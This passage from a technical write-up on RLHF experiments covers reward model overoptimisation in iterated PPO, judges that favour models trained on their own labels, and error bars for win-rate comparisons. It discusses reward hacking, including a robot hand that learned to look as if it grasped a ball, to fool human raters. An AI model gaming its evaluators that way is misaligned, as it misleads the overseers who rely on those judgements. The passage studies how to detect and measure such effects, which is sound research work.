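Fresh labels reduce overoptimisation but don't eliminate it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of PPO, with simulated labels on 1,000 prompts in each round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL, though some overoptimisation remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds to date worked best, but training it on only the latest round's labels also clearly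 beat the first round, so the benefit doesn't come only from having more labels.

Comparing methods at equal KL, as Tang and colleagues did, keeps the result from depending on where each run stops. This comparison works best for closely related losses. The OpenAI researchers found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-$N$ sampling for a similar gain, and they advise against using KL to compare different optimisation methods.

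The other option is to compare each method's best checkpoint and count the gold labels used to find it as part of the budget. But the highest score is likely to be an overestimate. If 20 checkpoints all had a true win rate of 60%, and each measurement had an independent error of about 1.5 points, the highest score would be about 63%. The reported score should therefore come from a separate set of prompts. Fixing the stopping point in advance uses no labels, but it may suit one method better than another.

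### When the labeller is also the judge

In most of these experiments, the same simulator labels the training pairs and judges the results. If the simulator favors something that people don't, such as bulleted lists, a method that learns this preference faster will appear to use its labels better.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge favours models trained on its own labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained one copy of Mistral-7B on each set of labels with DPO. Both judges then compared the two copies. The average bias score was 5.2%. At win rates near 50%, that corresponds to a model winning 52.6% of comparisons under its own labeller and 47.4% under the other judge. Supervised fine-tuning on responses written by the judge gave a score of 23.6%.

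In a label-budget experiment, every arm learns from the same simulator, so some of this bias cancels out, but it is hard to know how much without a second judge. In seven of eight settings, the gold judge used by Raychev and colleagues had preferred policies trained with judges that answer immediately over policies trained with judges that reason first. As a second judge, they used a larger model with different instructions and gave it 40 pairs of stories from each of two settings.

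| Judge that supplied the silver labels | Win rate implied by the gold ratings | Win rate under the second judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 69% | 43% (17 of 40) |
| 14 billion parameters | 82% | 63% (25 of 40) |

Raychev and colleagues call the second judge's overall result, 42 wins out of 80, inconclusive. But in both settings, the win rate implied by the gold ratings is above the 95% interval for the second judge's result, so the second judge doesn't seem to share the gold judge's preference as strongly. This may be partly because the gold judge answers immediately, like the judges used to train the policies it preferred. All of these models belong to the Qwen3 family, so a judge from a different family would have been a stronger check.

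Many automatic judges tend to give longer answers higher scores, so the experimenter can also compare win rates among pairs of similar length. If a method wins 62% of all comparisons but only 54% of those between answers of similar length, much of its lead may come from writing more. Some of that lead could still be deserved, because people sometimes prefer a fuller answer, so it is best to report both figures. One automatic score isn't enough. In Singhal and colleagues' chat experiment, D2PO led on the gold reward but trailed on AlpacaEval.

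Human evaluation measures human preferences directly, whereas the simulator only approximates them. It can also reveal problems that pairwise judging misses. In one of Raychev and colleagues' highly rated policies, 94% of the stories began with the same line. This repetition is hard to detect when comparing two stories at a time, but a person who reads 20 in a row will notice it. A small set of human judgements can also help correct a cheaper judge. When Li and colleagues used a held-out set to adjust GPT-4's verdicts, its bias towards related models fell from 17.8 to 7.3 points, measured against human labels.

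### How large a difference has to be

For a win rate $w$ measured on $n$ independent prompts, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

A 60% win rate measured on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 1.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of 57% to 63%. On 200 prompts, the standard error is 3.5 points and the interval is 53% to 67%.

The difference between two methods is noisier than either win rate, unless both methods answer the same prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each prompt and then averaging. The standard error becomes

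$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two methods' scores. With 1,000 prompts and win rates near 60%, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points if the methods answer different prompts. If they answer the same ones and $\rho$ is 0.5, it falls to 1.5. Even then, an experimenter would need about 4,700 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference.

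This makes label-efficiency ratios very uncertain. In the invented label curves, online DPO led by two points at 8,000 labels. If that lead has a 95% interval of three points either way and offline DPO's curve is exact, online DPO's true win rate could be anywhere from 63% to 69%. Offline DPO reaches 63% with 4,000 labels and, if it keeps gaining a point per doubling, 69% with 256,000. So instead of the estimated fourfold saving, online DPO could need anywhere from twice as many labels as offline DPO to 1/32 as many.

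Responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so five responses to each of 200 prompts give less information than 1,000 independent tests. Miller found that ignoring this grouping made the standard error on one reading test a third of its correct size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing found typical evaluations of language models give standard errors 40 to 60% too small. At that rate, the correct value for a reported standard error of 1.5 points would be between 2.5 and 3.8.

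An experiment with all six arms has 15 pairs to compare. If the tests were independent and the arms equally good, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 54%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired approach to a single test of several models, which the experimenter can run before comparing individual pairs.

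Evaluating on more prompts reduces the error from the choice of prompts, but not the error from the random seed used in training. Training the same method again with a different seed gives a different policy. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between one run of each method has a standard error of 2.8 points from the seeds alone. Three runs of each method reduce it to 1.6. When there isn't enough compute for repeat runs, *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests estimating this variation from how much the score varies between the last few checkpoints of one run. That estimate won't detect a run that went wrong early and stayed wrong.

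Wolf and colleagues used eight seeds for nearly every method, rather than the more usual three. When they started each round from a blend of earlier policies, the average improved but the most badly overoptimised seeds did not recover. A comparison should therefore show every run as well as the average. Each repeat should also draw a new set of labels, because a developer will buy only one set.

### What changes when people supply the labels

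Simulated labels are often too clean. The OpenAI researchers always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner. Aouad and colleagues tried both clean labels and labels sampled with Bradley-Terry probabilities. Sampling reversed 33.6% of the labels, but the $\sqrt{\log P}$ curve still fitted well.

Reversing 33.6% of labels probably adds more random noise than typical human labels contain. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If all their disagreements came from independent mistakes, each contractor would be wrong on about 16% of pairs. Two annotators who were each independently wrong on 33.6% of pairs would agree only 55% of the time.

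Random labeling mistakes should hurt arms A and D most, because they train the policy directly on each wrong label, and repeated passes train on it again. The other arms should be hurt less, because a reward model can average out conflicting labels on similar responses. But any error left in the reward model can affect thousands of silver labels or scores. Online arms also collect more labels on close pairs, where people make the most mistakes.

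Much human disagreement is systematic, though. Some people consistently prefer short answers and others long ones. Arms A, B and C collect all their labels at once, so those labels can easily come from many annotators. In D, E and F, a round of 200 labels might come from three people, and training would then shift the policy's next responses toward those three people's preferences. Using the same mix of annotators in every round would reduce this problem.

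Annotators' standards can also drift between rounds as they get tired, gain experience or receive new instructions. This would mainly hurt D, E and F, whose later labels could contradict their earlier ones. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping all the old labels, but their simulator's standards never changed, so keeping them all might not be best when standards drift. To check for drift, a developer can have annotators relabel 50 first-round pairs in each later round. At 73% agreement, the standard error is about six points, so this would detect only a large change, and the repeated labels count towards the budget.

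The hardest case is a mistake that nearly everyone makes. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without holding it. Fresh labels don't correct such a mistake, because people make it again on the new responses. The methods best at winning approval would probably be affected most, and a simulator whose judgements are correct by definition can't reveal the problem. To find it, the developer needs some slower evaluations that give people time to check the facts or run the code before choosing.
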